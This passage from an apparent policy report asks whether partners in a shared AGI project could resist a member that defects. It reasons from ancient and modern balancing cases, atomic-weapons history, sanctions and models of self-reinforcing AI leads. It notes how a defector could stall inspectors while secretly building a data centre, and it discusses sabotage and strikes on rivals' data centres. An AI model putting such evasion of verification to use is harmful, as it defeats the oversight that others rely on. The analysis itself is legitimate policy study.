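The Elmans cite such reversals as evidence that governments were responding to how the war was going rather than to domestic politics. This is mostly persuasive, though Italy could change course only after its king had dismissed Mussolini.

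### Did fear or the odds decide?

A leading state's successes usually make it both more frightening and harder to stop, so it is difficult to tell which change other states were responding to. The most useful evidence comes from moments when the danger a leader posed and the chance of stopping it pointed to different choices.

| State and date | Danger from the leader | Apparent chance of stopping it | What the state did |
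|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao, 279 BC | High | Fair, if Chu also fought | Made peace with Qin |
| Qin's last rivals, 230–221 BC | Extreme | Almost none | Fought on alone |
| Austria, 1809 | High | Better than it proved to be | Went to war |
| Austria and Prussia, 1812 | High | Poor | Sent Napoleon troops |
| Austria and Prussia, 1813 | Lower | Good | Fought Napoleon |
| Romania, 1940 | High | Poor | Joined Germany |
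| Britain, 1940 | Very high | Doubtful | Fought on |
| Romania, 1944 | Lower | Good | Changed sides |

On the continent, resistance to Napoleon and Hitler was generally weaker when they were strongest, and the coalitions against them grew once each had suffered a great defeat. This supports the view that governments paid more attention to their chances of success than to the size of the threat.

Qin's last rivals and Britain broke this pattern by fighting on when the odds looked poor. They probably did so because they expected little from submission. Qin was annexing its rivals outright, and Churchill thought a negotiated peace would be no better than defeat.

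The threshold game allows for both considerations, because a member needs less confidence in the others when it expects worse terms from the defector. If all five are needed and accommodation is worth 1 instead of 4, a 14% chance that the others will resist is enough, instead of 57%. If accommodation is worth nothing, any chance is enough. So the threat matters mainly through what a government expects to happen to it if it gives in. Bavaria benefited from siding with Napoleon for years and turned against him only when he was losing. A defector that left its partners prosperous would need a much smaller lead to deter them from resisting than one that planned to rule them.

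Zhao's decision in 279 BC is difficult to explain either way. The danger was high, Zhao and Chu together had a reasonable chance against Qin, and Zhao had no reason to expect good terms given Qin's record. Hui finds that Qin's rivals cared overwhelmingly about short-term gains, and Zhao had been busy with its own conquests. A partner in an AI project could make the same mistake if it cared more about a trade dispute or an election than about the defector's progress.

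The table is also weak because we seldom know what governments believed about the odds. If we infer that Prussia thought resistance hopeless because it gave in, the hypothesis becomes impossible to disprove. The advice of the British chiefs of staff and Metternich's report from Paris are better evidence because they predate the decisions they influenced. This report gives no such evidence for most rows.

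Another difficulty is that the large coalitions at the end were not purely balancing. Bavaria in 1813 and Romania in 1944 joined the side that was about to win, which Schweller would call bandwagoning. He describes this as a source of positive feedback, since each state that joins strengthens the winning side and gives the next state more reason to follow. The process helped Napoleon while he was winning, then helped the coalition that defeated him.

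The five members might therefore change sides together, and a visible setback to the defector, such as an embargo that halted its largest data centre, could bring back partners drifting towards it. But some state has to inflict that setback first. Russia did so in 1812; it was already returning to the British side when Napoleon invaded, and it had the space to retreat. Britain had the English Channel in 1940. None of the five equal partners would have such an advantage, unless it controlled something the defector needed or had a nuclear deterrent the defector couldn't yet defeat.

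### Famous cases and slow conquests

These three cases are a biased sample, because historians write most about the powers that came closest to dominating everyone else. They write less about those that coalitions stopped early. Several Chinese states, including Chu, Wei and Qi, were stopped this way, and they are much less famous than Qin. The best-known cases therefore make resistance seem to come later than it usually does.

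The studies in Kaufman and colleagues' edited book and Levy and Thompson's statistics on Europe reduce this problem by following whole systems for centuries, but they don't remove it. Ancient empires left inscriptions and archives, while small states that stayed free may have left few records, and rulers who had conquered their neighbours had good reason to make the result look inevitable.

The most serious difference from the AI case is that these events took years. Qin took 135 years from its first reforms to its final conquest, including 63 years after it had plainly become the main threat. Prussia returned to the war more than six years after its defeat at Jena, and Romania spent almost four years in Germany's pact before leaving it. In the earlier worked example, the defector went from a third of all capability to 45% in eight and a half months.

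Distance also slowed conquerors. The political scientist Robert Gilpin argued that expansion eventually costs more than it brings in, partly because an army weakens as it moves away from home. Napoleon and Hitler both wrecked their largest armies in Russia. John Vasquez concludes that overexpansion, rather than balancing, defeated Napoleon. Hui replies that overexpansion is hard to avoid, because a ruler who wants universal domination must eventually attack neutrals and his own followers. She adds that neither explanation is enough alone.

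An AI defector would face some difficulties of this kind, since it would need more chips and electricity as it grew, and soldiers if it wanted to hold territory. But software doesn't get weaker when copied to another continent, and a defector that could dominate its partners without occupying them might never have to risk invading a distant country.

Sweden and Romania could accommodate Germany in 1940 and change course later because Germany had not yet won. Governments that remember those cases may plan to accommodate a defector at first and resist once it suffers setbacks, but they won't be able to do so if its lead becomes decisive first.

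## What happened when one partner outgrew a shared alliance or weapons project?

Unlike Qin, Napoleon and Hitler, who threatened their neighbours largely with strength they had built themselves, a defector from an AGI project would have grown partly on its partners' money, chips and researchers. Athens outgrew its allies with their help in the fifth century BC, and the United States did the same in the wartime project to build an atomic bomb. India, a looser match, used other countries' civil nuclear technology to make a nuclear explosive. Its case also shows what can happen to penalties once the offender has what it wanted.

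### How Athens' allies paid for its navy

The Delian League began in 478 BC as an alliance of Greek cities against Persia. The cities asked Athens to lead because they hated the Spartan commander, Pausanias, who behaved like a despot. Sparta gave up the command without resisting because it wanted to leave the war and considered Athens a friend. Athens decided which members would supply ships and which would pay money, and fixed the first payments at 460 talents. (One talent paid a warship's crew for roughly a month.) The members kept the treasury on the island of Delos and made decisions in a common congress.

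Sparta had already missed one chance to hold Athens back. After the Persians withdrew, it asked the Athenians not to rebuild their city walls, mainly because the new Athenian navy alarmed Sparta's allies. The Athenian leader Themistocles went to Sparta and stalled while everyone in Athens worked on the wall. When reports of the work reached Sparta, he told the Spartans to send inspectors, and secretly told the Athenians to detain them. He admitted the truth once the wall was high enough to defend. The Spartans were annoyed but did nothing. A member of an AGI project that was secretly building its own data centre could use much the same tactics, and would need them only until the data centre was running.

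The allies' payments to Athens did more damage in the long run. Thucydides, in *History of the Peloponnesian War*, blames the allies for their own subjection. Most of them disliked serving far from home, so they gave money instead of ships. Athens spent the money on its own fleet, and cities that revolted lacked the resources and experience for war.

This effect can be strong even when no partner cheats or grows faster than the others. Suppose six partners have one unit of strength each, and five of them give a fifth of theirs to the sixth. The sixth now has 2 units out of 6, which puts it at Fiammenghi's security threshold of one third. If the five each give a third instead, it has 44%, just short of his absolute threshold. Members of an AGI project could cause the same shift by paying for computing power on one member's territory or by sending their best researchers to work there. Forethought's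 plan to keep half of the computing power outside the United States would limit this danger.

Naxos was the first city to leave the Delian League, around 470 BC, and Athens besieged it and forced it back in. Thasos revolted in 465 in a quarrel over trading posts and a mine. It lost a sea battle and appealed to Sparta, which secretly promised to invade Athenian territory. Then an earthquake struck Sparta and its serfs rebelled, so Sparta never sent help. Thasos held out into a third year before it pulled down its walls, surrendered its ships, gave up the mine and agreed to pay tribute.

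Mytilene, the chief city of Lesbos, had better prospects when it revolted in 428. It still had its own fleet, and Athens was fighting Sparta and suffering from plague. But its neighbours Tenedos and Methymna told the Athenians about the plan, so Mytilene had to revolt before its ships and harbour defences were ready.

Mytilene's envoys went to Olympia to ask Sparta and its allies for help. In Thucydides' version of their speech, they say that the members of the Athenian-led league were too numerous to unite in their own defence. Athens had first led the stronger cities against the weaker ones, so the stronger cities had no natural allies left when Athens turned on them. If Athens had begun with Mytilene, they argue, the other members would still have had their own forces and a strong city to unite around. They also say that an alliance is secure only when each side is equally afraid of the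 other.

The Mytileneans had good reason to present the revolt as self-defence, since they had sent ships on Athens' campaigns for decades. The Athenian politician Cleon replied that the revolt was plain aggression, because Mytilene had been independent and highly honoured. Both sides may have been right about the facts. Good treatment kept Mytilene in the league for 50 years, but the Mytileneans were never convinced that it would last once Athens no longer needed them.

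Sparta accepted Mytilene as an ally and called for an invasion of Athenian territory. Its other allies were busy with the harvest and came slowly. Athens manned another hundred ships to show that it could fight in two places at once, and the Spartans went home. They later sent a fleet to Lesbos, but it arrived after Mytilene had surrendered. The Athenian assembly voted to kill every man in the city, then reversed its decision the next day.

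As in the threshold game, stopping Athens required several cities to act together, but these three revolted years apart. The two that looked to an outside protector didn't get help in time. Partners that hope a rival superpower will rescue them from an AI defector might not get help in time either.

The five partners would be better placed to act together than Athens's allies were. Athens stayed in charge of the league and punished the members that tried to leave, so each city had its own quarrel at its own time. A defector would abandon all five partners on the same day, which would give them a common grievance and an obvious moment to respond. There would also be far fewer governments to coordinate than there were cities in the league. But Athens took decades to turn its allies into subjects, and an AI defector might need only months.

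### Britain loses its share of the atomic project

Britain was ahead of the United States when it began serious work on an atomic bomb. A government committee concluded in July 1941 that a uranium bomb was feasible. A year later, according to the British Academy's *Chronology*, the minister in charge advised Churchill that the project was so large and expensive that Britain had to move its design work and staff to the United States.

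In the *Quebec Agreement* (1943), Churchill and Roosevelt agreed that Britain and the United States would not use the bomb against each other, or against anyone else without each other's consent. The agreement also let the American president decide Britain's share of any postwar commercial benefits. In *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), they agreed at Hyde Park that full collaboration would continue after Japan's defeat unless both governments chose to end it.

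Atomic cooperation between the United States and Britain broke down within a year of Japan's surrender, as Arneson describes in a State Department memorandum, *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*. In November 1945 the American, British and Canadian leaders signed a statement in favour of "full and effective cooperation". Britain then announced that it would build large reactors to make plutonium, and the Americans balked at helping to build them in a country so exposed to attack. They also argued that they would have to register any new agreement with the United Nations, which could upset the talks there on international control. The Canadian member of the joint committee supported them on this point.

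The prime minister, Clement Attlee, protested that Britain had given up its own work for the joint project and was entitled to the results. President Truman answered that he had thought the promised cooperation covered only basic science. In August 1946 Congress passed the McMahon Act, which banned sharing nuclear information even with close allies.

Britain still had some leverage, because the two countries were splitting new uranium ore equally. It had no plants ready to use its half, so ore piled up in Britain while the American programme ran short. Washington reopened talks in November 1947, largely to get at this stockpile. Under the arrangement reached in January 1948, the United States received most of the ore, and Britain got an exchange of information in nine areas, which the Americans interpreted more narrowly than Britain wanted. The arrangement also replaced the Quebec Agreement,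 so Britain lost its right to consent to the use of the bomb. Almost three years later, Truman gave reporters the impression that he might use the bomb in Korea. Holloway writes in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962* that Attlee flew to Washington for reassurance.

A scarce input therefore brought the stronger partner back to negotiations, but Britain gave it up for little in return. The bargain was defensible, because Britain had more ore than it could use and wanted American friendship. A member of an AGI project that made chip equipment would have much more leverage, though it would also be tempted to trade that leverage for partial access.

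By then Britain had decided to build its own bomb. Attlee and five other ministers made the decision on 8 January 1947, in a committee that met only once. They left out the two economic ministers who had objected to the cost of an enrichment plant the previous October. At the October meeting, the foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, had insisted on having "the bloody Union Jack on top of it". *What's the Context?* (2022), by British government historians, stresses how vulnerable Britain felt. NATO was still more than two years away, and no treaty obliged the United States to use its bombs to defend Britain.

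Britain built up its own strength (internal balancing) while staying aligned with the United States, which had just ended nuclear cooperation with it. It did both because it feared the Soviet Union most and wanted the Americans on its side, but also feared that they might not come to its aid or might ignore its views. According to the British Academy's account of the motives behind the British bomb, Britain wanted influence in Washington and a part in deterring the Soviet Union. The account finds hardly any trace of the idea that a great nation should trust nobody but itself. By Brooks and Wohlforth's test, this was scarcely balancing against the United States, since Britain would probably have wanted a bomb even if America had been weaker.

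Britain tested its first bomb in October 1952, almost six years after deciding to build it. Four weeks later the United States tested a hydrogen bomb. Britain then set out to build its own, and on 8 November 1957 it exploded a 1.8-megaton device. Two weeks earlier, President Eisenhower had agreed to seek an amendment to the McMahon Act. Congress amended the law in June 1958, and the two governments signed a new treaty on 3 July, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The Mutual Defense Agreement*.

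Britain probably regained American cooperation partly by making itself worth cooperating with, since the Americans had less reason to keep secrets from a country that was working them out for itself. But the Soviet Union had launched Sputnik less than three weeks before Eisenhower's promise, which gave him another reason to want capable allies. Cooperation also did not make the two countries equal. When the United States cancelled the Skybolt missile in 1962, British ministers found that they could not afford to develop a replacement alone, and bought American Polaris missiles.

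A partner that an AI defector had shut out might try to copy Britain by staying friendly while it built its own system, but Britain had a fixed standard to meet. A bomb that could destroy a city in 1952 could still destroy one in 1957, so a small arsenal was useful even next to a huge one. By contrast, an AI system that matched the defector's best model from six years earlier might be worth very little.

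### The Soviet response to the American monopoly

The Soviet Union had been America's ally against Germany but had no part in the atomic project, except through its spies. Stalin ordered a crash programme on 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima. He expected the Americans to use the bomb to extract concessions. Holloway describes Stalin's response as a policy of "tenacity and steadfastness", in which he refused to compromise for fear of looking weak. Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995) quotes Holloway on the two Soviet aims, to break the American monopoly and, until then, to keep the United States from gaining politically from it.

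Stalin was careful all the same. *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, a book chapter on these years, lists confrontations that he avoided or ended. He accepted Truman's refusal to give him an occupation zone in Japan and dropped his demand for control of the Turkish Straits. In 1948 he blockaded West Berlin but made few preparations for a wider war, and he ended the blockade after the Western airlift defeated it. The chapter attributes this restraint partly to fear of the bomb, but notes that there is little direct evidence of what Soviet leaders thought during the Berlin crisis.

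The American arsenal grew from 2 warheads in 1945 to 170 in 1949, doubling on average every seven and a half months. That is close to the defector's pace in the earlier worked example, yet the lead was not decisive. In mid-1948 the Americans could prepare only two bombs a day. Later that year their bomber crews flew 303 practice runs, and about half of the simulated bombs landed more than 10,000 feet from the target. A military committee reported in May 1949 that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. American officials thought the Soviet army could overrun continental Europe in about six months.

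The Soviet Union could therefore refuse concessions without much risk of immediate defeat while it caught up. It tested its own bomb on 29 August 1949, several years before the CIA had thought likely. A nuclear-armed member of an AGI project might be able to resist in the same way while it worked on its own AI. But advanced AI, unlike an atomic bomb, may speed up the research that improves it, and taking four years to catch up with that kind of lead would be much riskier.

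### Threats before a breach and punishment after it

Some of the five partners would have neither a large army nor a realistic chance of matching the defector's AI, so they would have to depend on embargoes and other penalties. India has faced such penalties twice without giving up its nuclear weapons.

India never signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it had accepted nuclear technology for peaceful use. When it set off a nuclear device in 1974, the main exporting countries responded by creating what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The group's own account, *The History of the NSG*, dates its first export guidelines to 1978. The suppliers did not unite at once. French diplomats warned that the American proposal was on "dangerous ground", and France joined only after Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, gave assurances, according to the National Security Archive's *Declassified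 Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative*.

In May 1998 India tested nuclear weapons, and Pakistan followed within weeks. American law required the president to impose sanctions on both. *The Economic Impacts of the 1998 Sanctions on India and Pakistan* (Morrow and Carriere, 1999) counts 14 countries that suspended aid, though only Japan's cuts were large. Between April and June, net capital flow into India was $4.2 billion lower than a year earlier, a drop equal to about 1% of its economy. India then raised more than $4 billion by selling bonds to Indians abroad, and by October its currency reserves were higher than before the tests.

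The sanctions did not last long. In July Congress exempted food exports so that American farmers could keep selling wheat to Pakistan, and in November President Clinton waived most of the other measures. The Congressional Research Service traces the removal of the rest to September 2001, when the attacks on the United States made Pakistan's help in Afghanistan valuable and Washington wanted to treat India equally. In 2005 President Bush offered India full cooperation on civil nuclear energy. Three years later, as the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *NSG Public Statement* (2008) records, the group adopted by consensus an American proposal on nuclear trade with India. This exception to the group's rules let members supply India's civil programme under international safeguards, although India kept its weapons. The suppliers had formed the group in response to India's first nuclear test, in 1974.

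Senator Richard Lugar complained in 1998 that the threat of sanctions had deterred neither India nor Pakistan, according to the Arms Control Association's *Confrontation and Retreat*. The political scientist Nicholas Miller thinks this misses most of the effect of sanctions. His *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) argues that since the late 1970s, when Congress made the American threat credible, sanctions have kept other states from starting nuclear weapons programmes but have failed to stop those already under way. His evidence is statistics for countries around the world from 1950 to 2000, a new data set of American sanctions, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan.

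The success of threatening sanctions is hard to see because states that fear them back down before any are imposed. For example, 20 governments might want a bomb. Fifteen might drop the idea because they depend heavily on American trade and protection, while the other five carry on despite being sanctioned. Anyone who studied only the sanctions that were imposed would find that they failed every time, although the threat had stopped three quarters of the programmes.

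A little algebra shows why timing matters. Let *V* be what the weapon is worth to a government, *L* its loss if others punish it, and *q* the probability that they will. It is deterred only if

*q* × *L* > *V*.

Suppose a government values a weapons programme at 4 (*V*), would lose 10 if punished for it (*L*), and puts the chance of punishment at 0.3 (*q*). It will start the programme, because its expected loss is only 3. If it then learns that punishment is certain, it should stop, because the expected loss rises to 10. South Korea and Taiwan may have been in this position. Both began work before the American threat was fully credible and held back later, as Nicholas Miller of Brown University notes. Even certain punishment would not deter a government whose *V* is greater than its *L*.

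A weakness of Miller's statistics is that the states that depended most on the United States often had its military protection too, so some of them may have given up the bomb because they felt safe without it. His case studies of South Korea and Taiwan help, because both faced serious threats. But the effect of protection is difficult to separate from the effect of fearing its loss.

If Miller is right, the members of an AGI project should agree on penalties before anyone defects, and preferably make them automatic. They should also be willing to lift the penalties, since a defector that could never regain its place in the project would have little reason to turn back. CNAS (2019), a Washington think tank, says that laws making sanctions mandatory strengthened American deterrence, but warns that sanctions lose their force when governments expect punishment even after they comply.

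His argument is less encouraging about what happens after a breach. A member that defects despite a well-known threat has probably calculated that it can bear the punishment, so the five would be trying to punish the kind of state on which sanctions work worst. A decisive advantage would also be worth far more than a bomb, which raises *V*, while *L* would fall as the defector learned to do without its partners' chips and markets.

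In Miller's cases, the strongest country in the world threatened states that depended on it, whereas the five would be threatening a state stronger than any of them. The suppliers risked little by accepting India's bomb, because India was never going to dominate them. The five would have a much stronger motive to keep their sanctions in place, but probably less power to make them hurt.

### Comparing the partners' choices

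| Who faced the stronger or offending state | What they controlled | Second protector or rival | How fast the gap grew | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naxos and Thasos, about 470–463 BC | Little naval strength; Thasos also had a mine | Sparta promised to help Thasos but could not | Over about a decade | Revolted separately and lost |
| Mytilene, 428 BC | Its own fleet | Sparta, whose help came too late | Over 50 years | Stayed loyal, then revolted and lost |
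| Britain, 1946–1958 | Uranium ore and experienced scientists | The Soviet Union, which it feared more than the United States | Already wide in 1946; wider after the 1952 hydrogen bomb | Built its own bomb and remained an ally |
| Soviet Union, 1945–1949 | A large army and spies in the atomic project | No stronger protector | From 2 American warheads to 170 in four years | Built its own bomb and avoided war |
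| Nuclear suppliers facing India, 1974–2008 | Technology, loans and aid | Other sources of capital for India | Slowly, with 24 years between tests | Punished India, then accepted its bomb |

Only Britain and the Soviet Union got what the stronger state tried to withhold, and both could make it themselves. Most of Athens' allies had given up that ability when they chose to pay Athens instead of building ships. The capabilities a partner keeps at home while the alliance holds may therefore matter more than how angry it is after the breach.

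A common enemy also mattered a great deal. Britain had good reason to resent the United States, but it could not risk a serious quarrel while it feared the Soviet Union. The Mytileneans said their fears began when Athens eased its war on Persia and turned to subduing its allies. Members that feared an outside superpower more than the defector might protest the breach but stay on the defector's side, as Britain did. Without such an enemy, they would have less reason to forgive the breach.

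None of these partners formed a lasting coalition against the state that had outgrown them. That should only slightly lower the expectation that the five would form one, because the cases are few and famous, and Britain's only other possible partner was Canada. The nuclear suppliers did act together, but against a state weaker than their leading member.

Time is the biggest obstacle to following the British or Soviet example. A partner that started from nothing after the breach would almost certainly be too late. But a partner that already had trained staff, working data centres and a full copy of the project's latest model would start much closer to the defector than Britain was to the United States in 1946, when returning British scientists had to rebuild much of the work from what they knew.

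## Would the remaining members believe that the lead was insurmountable?

A partner with trained staff, working data centres and a copy of the latest model will try to catch up only if it thinks it still can. Its government has to judge this before anyone knows the answer. Two governments with the same interests and the same fear of the defector may therefore choose opposite sides if they disagree about how AI will progress.

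### Why a lead in AI might keep growing

Most technological leads shrink as competitors copy the leader. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), a study from the American research organisation RAND, models when an AI lead would grow instead. It tracks the gaps between a leader and a follower in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and their hardware. Sytsma calls the lead a decisive economic advantage if it reinforces itself until the follower has no policy that could restore the balance in time to matter.

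This can happen because better AI speeds up the research that produces still better AI. But Sytsma shows that it can also happen without any such acceleration. Wide use of AI generates experience that improves the technology, better technology encourages wider use, and the profits pay for more chips. Leaving hardware limits aside, a simplified version of the model is

yearly change in technology gap = *b* × deployment gap − *a* × technology gap

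yearly change in deployment gap = *r* × technology gap − *d* × deployment gap.

Here *a* and *d* measure how fast each gap closes through imitation, *b* measures how much the leader learns from using AI more widely, and *r* measures how strongly improvements in AI encourage wider use. A lead grows if *b* × *r* is greater than *a* × *d* and fades if *b* × *r* is smaller. The table applies this test to two of Sytsma's illustrative cases.

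| Case | *a* × *d* | *b* × *r* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall (little learning from use) | 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625 | 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 | The lead fades |
| Deployment flywheel (a great deal of learning) | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | The lead grows |

Sytsma's full model, which includes hardware, gives the same results. He also ran thousands of simulations with different assumptions and found that modest early leads sometimes faded and sometimes compounded into extreme dominance. The follower gained much more by acting while the gap was small. Once a lead came from self-improving AI research, the follower could usually do little about it.

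The partners should not treat the share of simulations that end in dominance as a probability. Sytsma had no evidence about *b* and *r*, so he let each take any value between zero and one. If *a* and *d* are both 0.2, a lead grows in the simplified version for about 83% of the pairs in that range, so the result depends heavily on the choice of range. The model is more useful for identifying what the partners would need to find out.

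They would also need to know whether AI was already accelerating research. The best recent evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which the independent evaluator spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI probably accounts for most of the increase. The range is wide, from about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

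Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why a doubling in the pace of AI progress implies a much larger increase in researchers' effective labour. Progress depends on better algorithms and more computing power for training. If only algorithmic progress has sped up, it must be two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, effective labour must have grown by the square of the algorithmic speed-up, or roughly four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about ten because the easiest discoveries are made first. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

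If better models then speed up researchers even more, progress could keep accelerating. Cotra calculates that a naive extrapolation leads within a year to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work. A partner that believed this would think it had very little time left to resist.

Faster progress at one company does not prove that its lead is growing, because its competitors may be speeding up too. When METR counted models from all developers, it found progress only 1.4 times as fast as before, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Still, a constant delay becomes more dangerous when everyone accelerates. If all developers progress twice as fast, a partner six months behind lacks what used to be a year's progress.

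Alex Amadori and colleagues included these dynamics in a 2025 model of AI geopolitics. If highly automated research gives the leader overwhelming military capabilities and no agreement stops the race, they expect one of three outcomes: one superpower dominates, a trailing superpower attacks before it is too late, or someone loses control of the AI. Their conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that such capabilities are possible, which the partners would disagree about.

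### Why the lead might not become decisive

A state can have the best AI and still be slow to turn it into power. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), on competition between the United States and China, argues that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance. A state with AGI would still need to apply it to valuable tasks at a reasonable cost, and might sometimes fail. A defector with AI that was excellent at designing weapons could still need factories, test ranges and trained crews before it had the weapons.

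Imitation could also be fast. Sytsma estimates how quickly a technology gap might widen through automated research alone. He assumes that automation makes software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress matters for technology in general, and that the leader keeps a quarter of the speed-up after others have copied what they can. The gap would then double in about 16 months. If the leader kept only a twentieth, doubling would take more than six years. Former partners should be unusually good at copying the defector, because they would start from much of the same code and many of their engineers would have worked alongside the defector's.

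The partners may control supplies that the defector's research needs. In Cotra's calculation, a tenfold increase in effective labour makes algorithms improve only about 3.2 times as fast, because computing power for experiments does not increase with it. If the defector lost half of that computing power, the figure would fall to about 2.2, which would slow the research considerably but not stop it. The slowdown could be greater in practice, since the AI systems doing the research also run on chips.

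Military dominance is harder still to achieve. In "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that the leader in superintelligence will have a decisive military advantage, although countries can fall behind in one or two ordinary military technologies without losing the balance of power. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept this claim for the sake of argument, but say it would require an extremely rapid jump in military capability, because other states could otherwise build their own systems and keep rough parity. The jump would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence. A partner with nuclear weapons could therefore accept that the defector would dominate the world economy and still deny that the lead was decisive.

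In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) base a policy on doubts that such a lead would be insurmountable. They think an all-out race is dangerous because it rests on the expectation that the first state to reach AGI will have an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, so that the country can avoid disaster whatever course AI takes. The measures that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry inspired their strategy.

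The five partners could try something similar by protecting their power grids, dispersing their data centres and preparing their armed forces to work without vulnerable networks. These measures would be useful even if the lead faded. But Frelinger and Mueller are advising a superpower, and a smaller state might not be able to pay for enough protection. If the defector's AI improved quickly, new means of attack could also appear faster than the partners could defend against them. Waiting out the lead is a good plan only for a partner that expects its defences to hold while it remains weaker.

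### Why partners could disagree about the same evidence

The five governments would not see the defector's best systems, so they would judge its lead partly by its public models, which can be misleading. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's released models could argue that, apart from one jump, the pace of progress had not changed. Adding METR's data on unreleased models makes the acceleration clear.

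Anthropic's reports show how an insider's view can differ from the public's. In August 2026 the company told the public that AI had made its research much faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two but added that the company might plausibly have exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the mid-July models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

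The difference between 1.97 and two is trivial, but the numbers fell on either side of a threshold that mattered to readers. Governments might also set a threshold, such as a capability that would trigger an embargo, and then argue over whether the defector had crossed it.

More access would not necessarily end the disagreement. According to METR's assessment, much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were uncertain how to put it together. The public data are also inconclusive. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds strong evidence of faster progress in three of four measures, but several different curves fit each measure well, so Epoch cannot give a precise growth rate. Depending on the curve, the partners might have two years or six months.

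Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter most here, those useful for AI research, are also getting harder to measure. When a model gets nearly every question on a test right, a better model can hardly score higher. The partners could then see no change in the scores just as the defector was pulling away.

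The defector could gain by understating or overstating its lead, and a weak defector would make the same boasts as a strong one, so the partners should discount anything it merely announces. They should give more weight to a feat that a weaker state could not perform, such as breaking a well-tested cipher or solving a scientific problem on which everyone else had failed.

The partners could doubt that the lead was insurmountable even after the defector demonstrated a real capability. Breaking a code would show that the defector had a dangerous ability, but not that it could disable nuclear submarines or that its lead would last. The defector would also lose an advantage, because the partners would replace the code. A cautious defector might prefer to keep its best weapons secret, but then it could not use them to intimidate the partners.

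The project's remaining engineers would know more about the defector than outsiders would, including which model it started from, which research directions looked promising, and how its data centres worked. But this knowledge would soon be out of date. If the defector's capability doubled every six months, an estimate based on year-old knowledge would be too low by a factor of four. Engineers who remembered the defector's old failures might also be slow to accept that it had overcome them.

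That knowledge would be spread unevenly. A detail might alarm a member that had hosted the project's main research team but mean nothing to a member that had mostly contributed money. The member that contributed money might then suspect the other of exaggerating to get help.

Members' interests would also affect these judgements. A government that fears the cost of an embargo has an incentive to believe the experts who predict a plateau, and one that wants the defector's technology may be quick to declare the race over. Because the evidence is so ambiguous, both could find credible scientists who agree with them.

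### How each belief leads to a response

Let *p* be a government's estimate of the probability that the lead will become decisive if nobody stops it, and let *s* be its estimate of the probability that resistance will succeed. To keep the example simple, suppose resistance would certainly fail without this government's help. As in the threshold game, free independence is worth 10, independence after a costly struggle is worth 7, and failed resistance is worth 0. A government that joins early gets 5 whether or not the lead lasts. One that waits and has to submit later gets only 3, because the defector needs it less by then. The expected values are

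wait: 10 − 7*p*

resist: 7 − 7*p*(1 − *s*)

join early: 5.

| What the government believes | *p* | *s* | Wait | Resist | Join early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lead will probably fade | 0.3 | 0.8 | **7.9** | 6.6 | 5.0 |
| The lead will probably become decisive, but the partners can stop it | 0.8 | 0.8 | 4.4 | **5.9** | 5.0 |
| The lead will probably become decisive, and the partners can't stop it | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4.4 | 2.5 | **5.0** |

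All three governments have the same payoffs and choose differently only because their beliefs differ. Resistance is never the best choice here for a government that puts *s* below 60%, however certain it is that the lead will become decisive. So experts who convince a government of the danger without offering a plan to stop it could push that government towards the defector.

CNAS divides the US–Chinese competition into four phases that roughly match these beliefs. In the first, both states are pursuing AGI, and neither has much reason to think the race is over. In the second, one is about to achieve AGI, and the other has the strongest reason to act. In the third, only one has AGI, and the other must judge whether it can still catch up. In the fourth, both have it.

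Accommodation looks most attractive in the third phase, but CNAS does not treat the race as lost at that point. It recommends that the United States prepare to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China gets AGI first. The five partners might reason the same way if they thought a member could have AGI without having a decisive advantage.

The phases also help explain how a coalition could fail without any partner changing its preferences. CNAS warns that the phases may blur together if AGI arrives gradually or out of sight. One partner might think the defector was close to AGI and call for an embargo, while another thought it already had AGI and opened talks. A third might think AGI was years away and do nothing. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) introduces a collection of papers in which experts consider whether the greatest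 risks come from this ambiguous period or from the race itself. For the partners, the two would overlap, since they would have to decide during the race without knowing how far it had gone.

### When the partners might attack

A government may consider sabotage or force if it thinks the lead is about to become decisive and an embargo would work too slowly. Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to sabotage any bid for sole dominance, using methods that could range from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They think such sabotage is easy enough that the threat of it already restrains the AI superpowers, and they call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.

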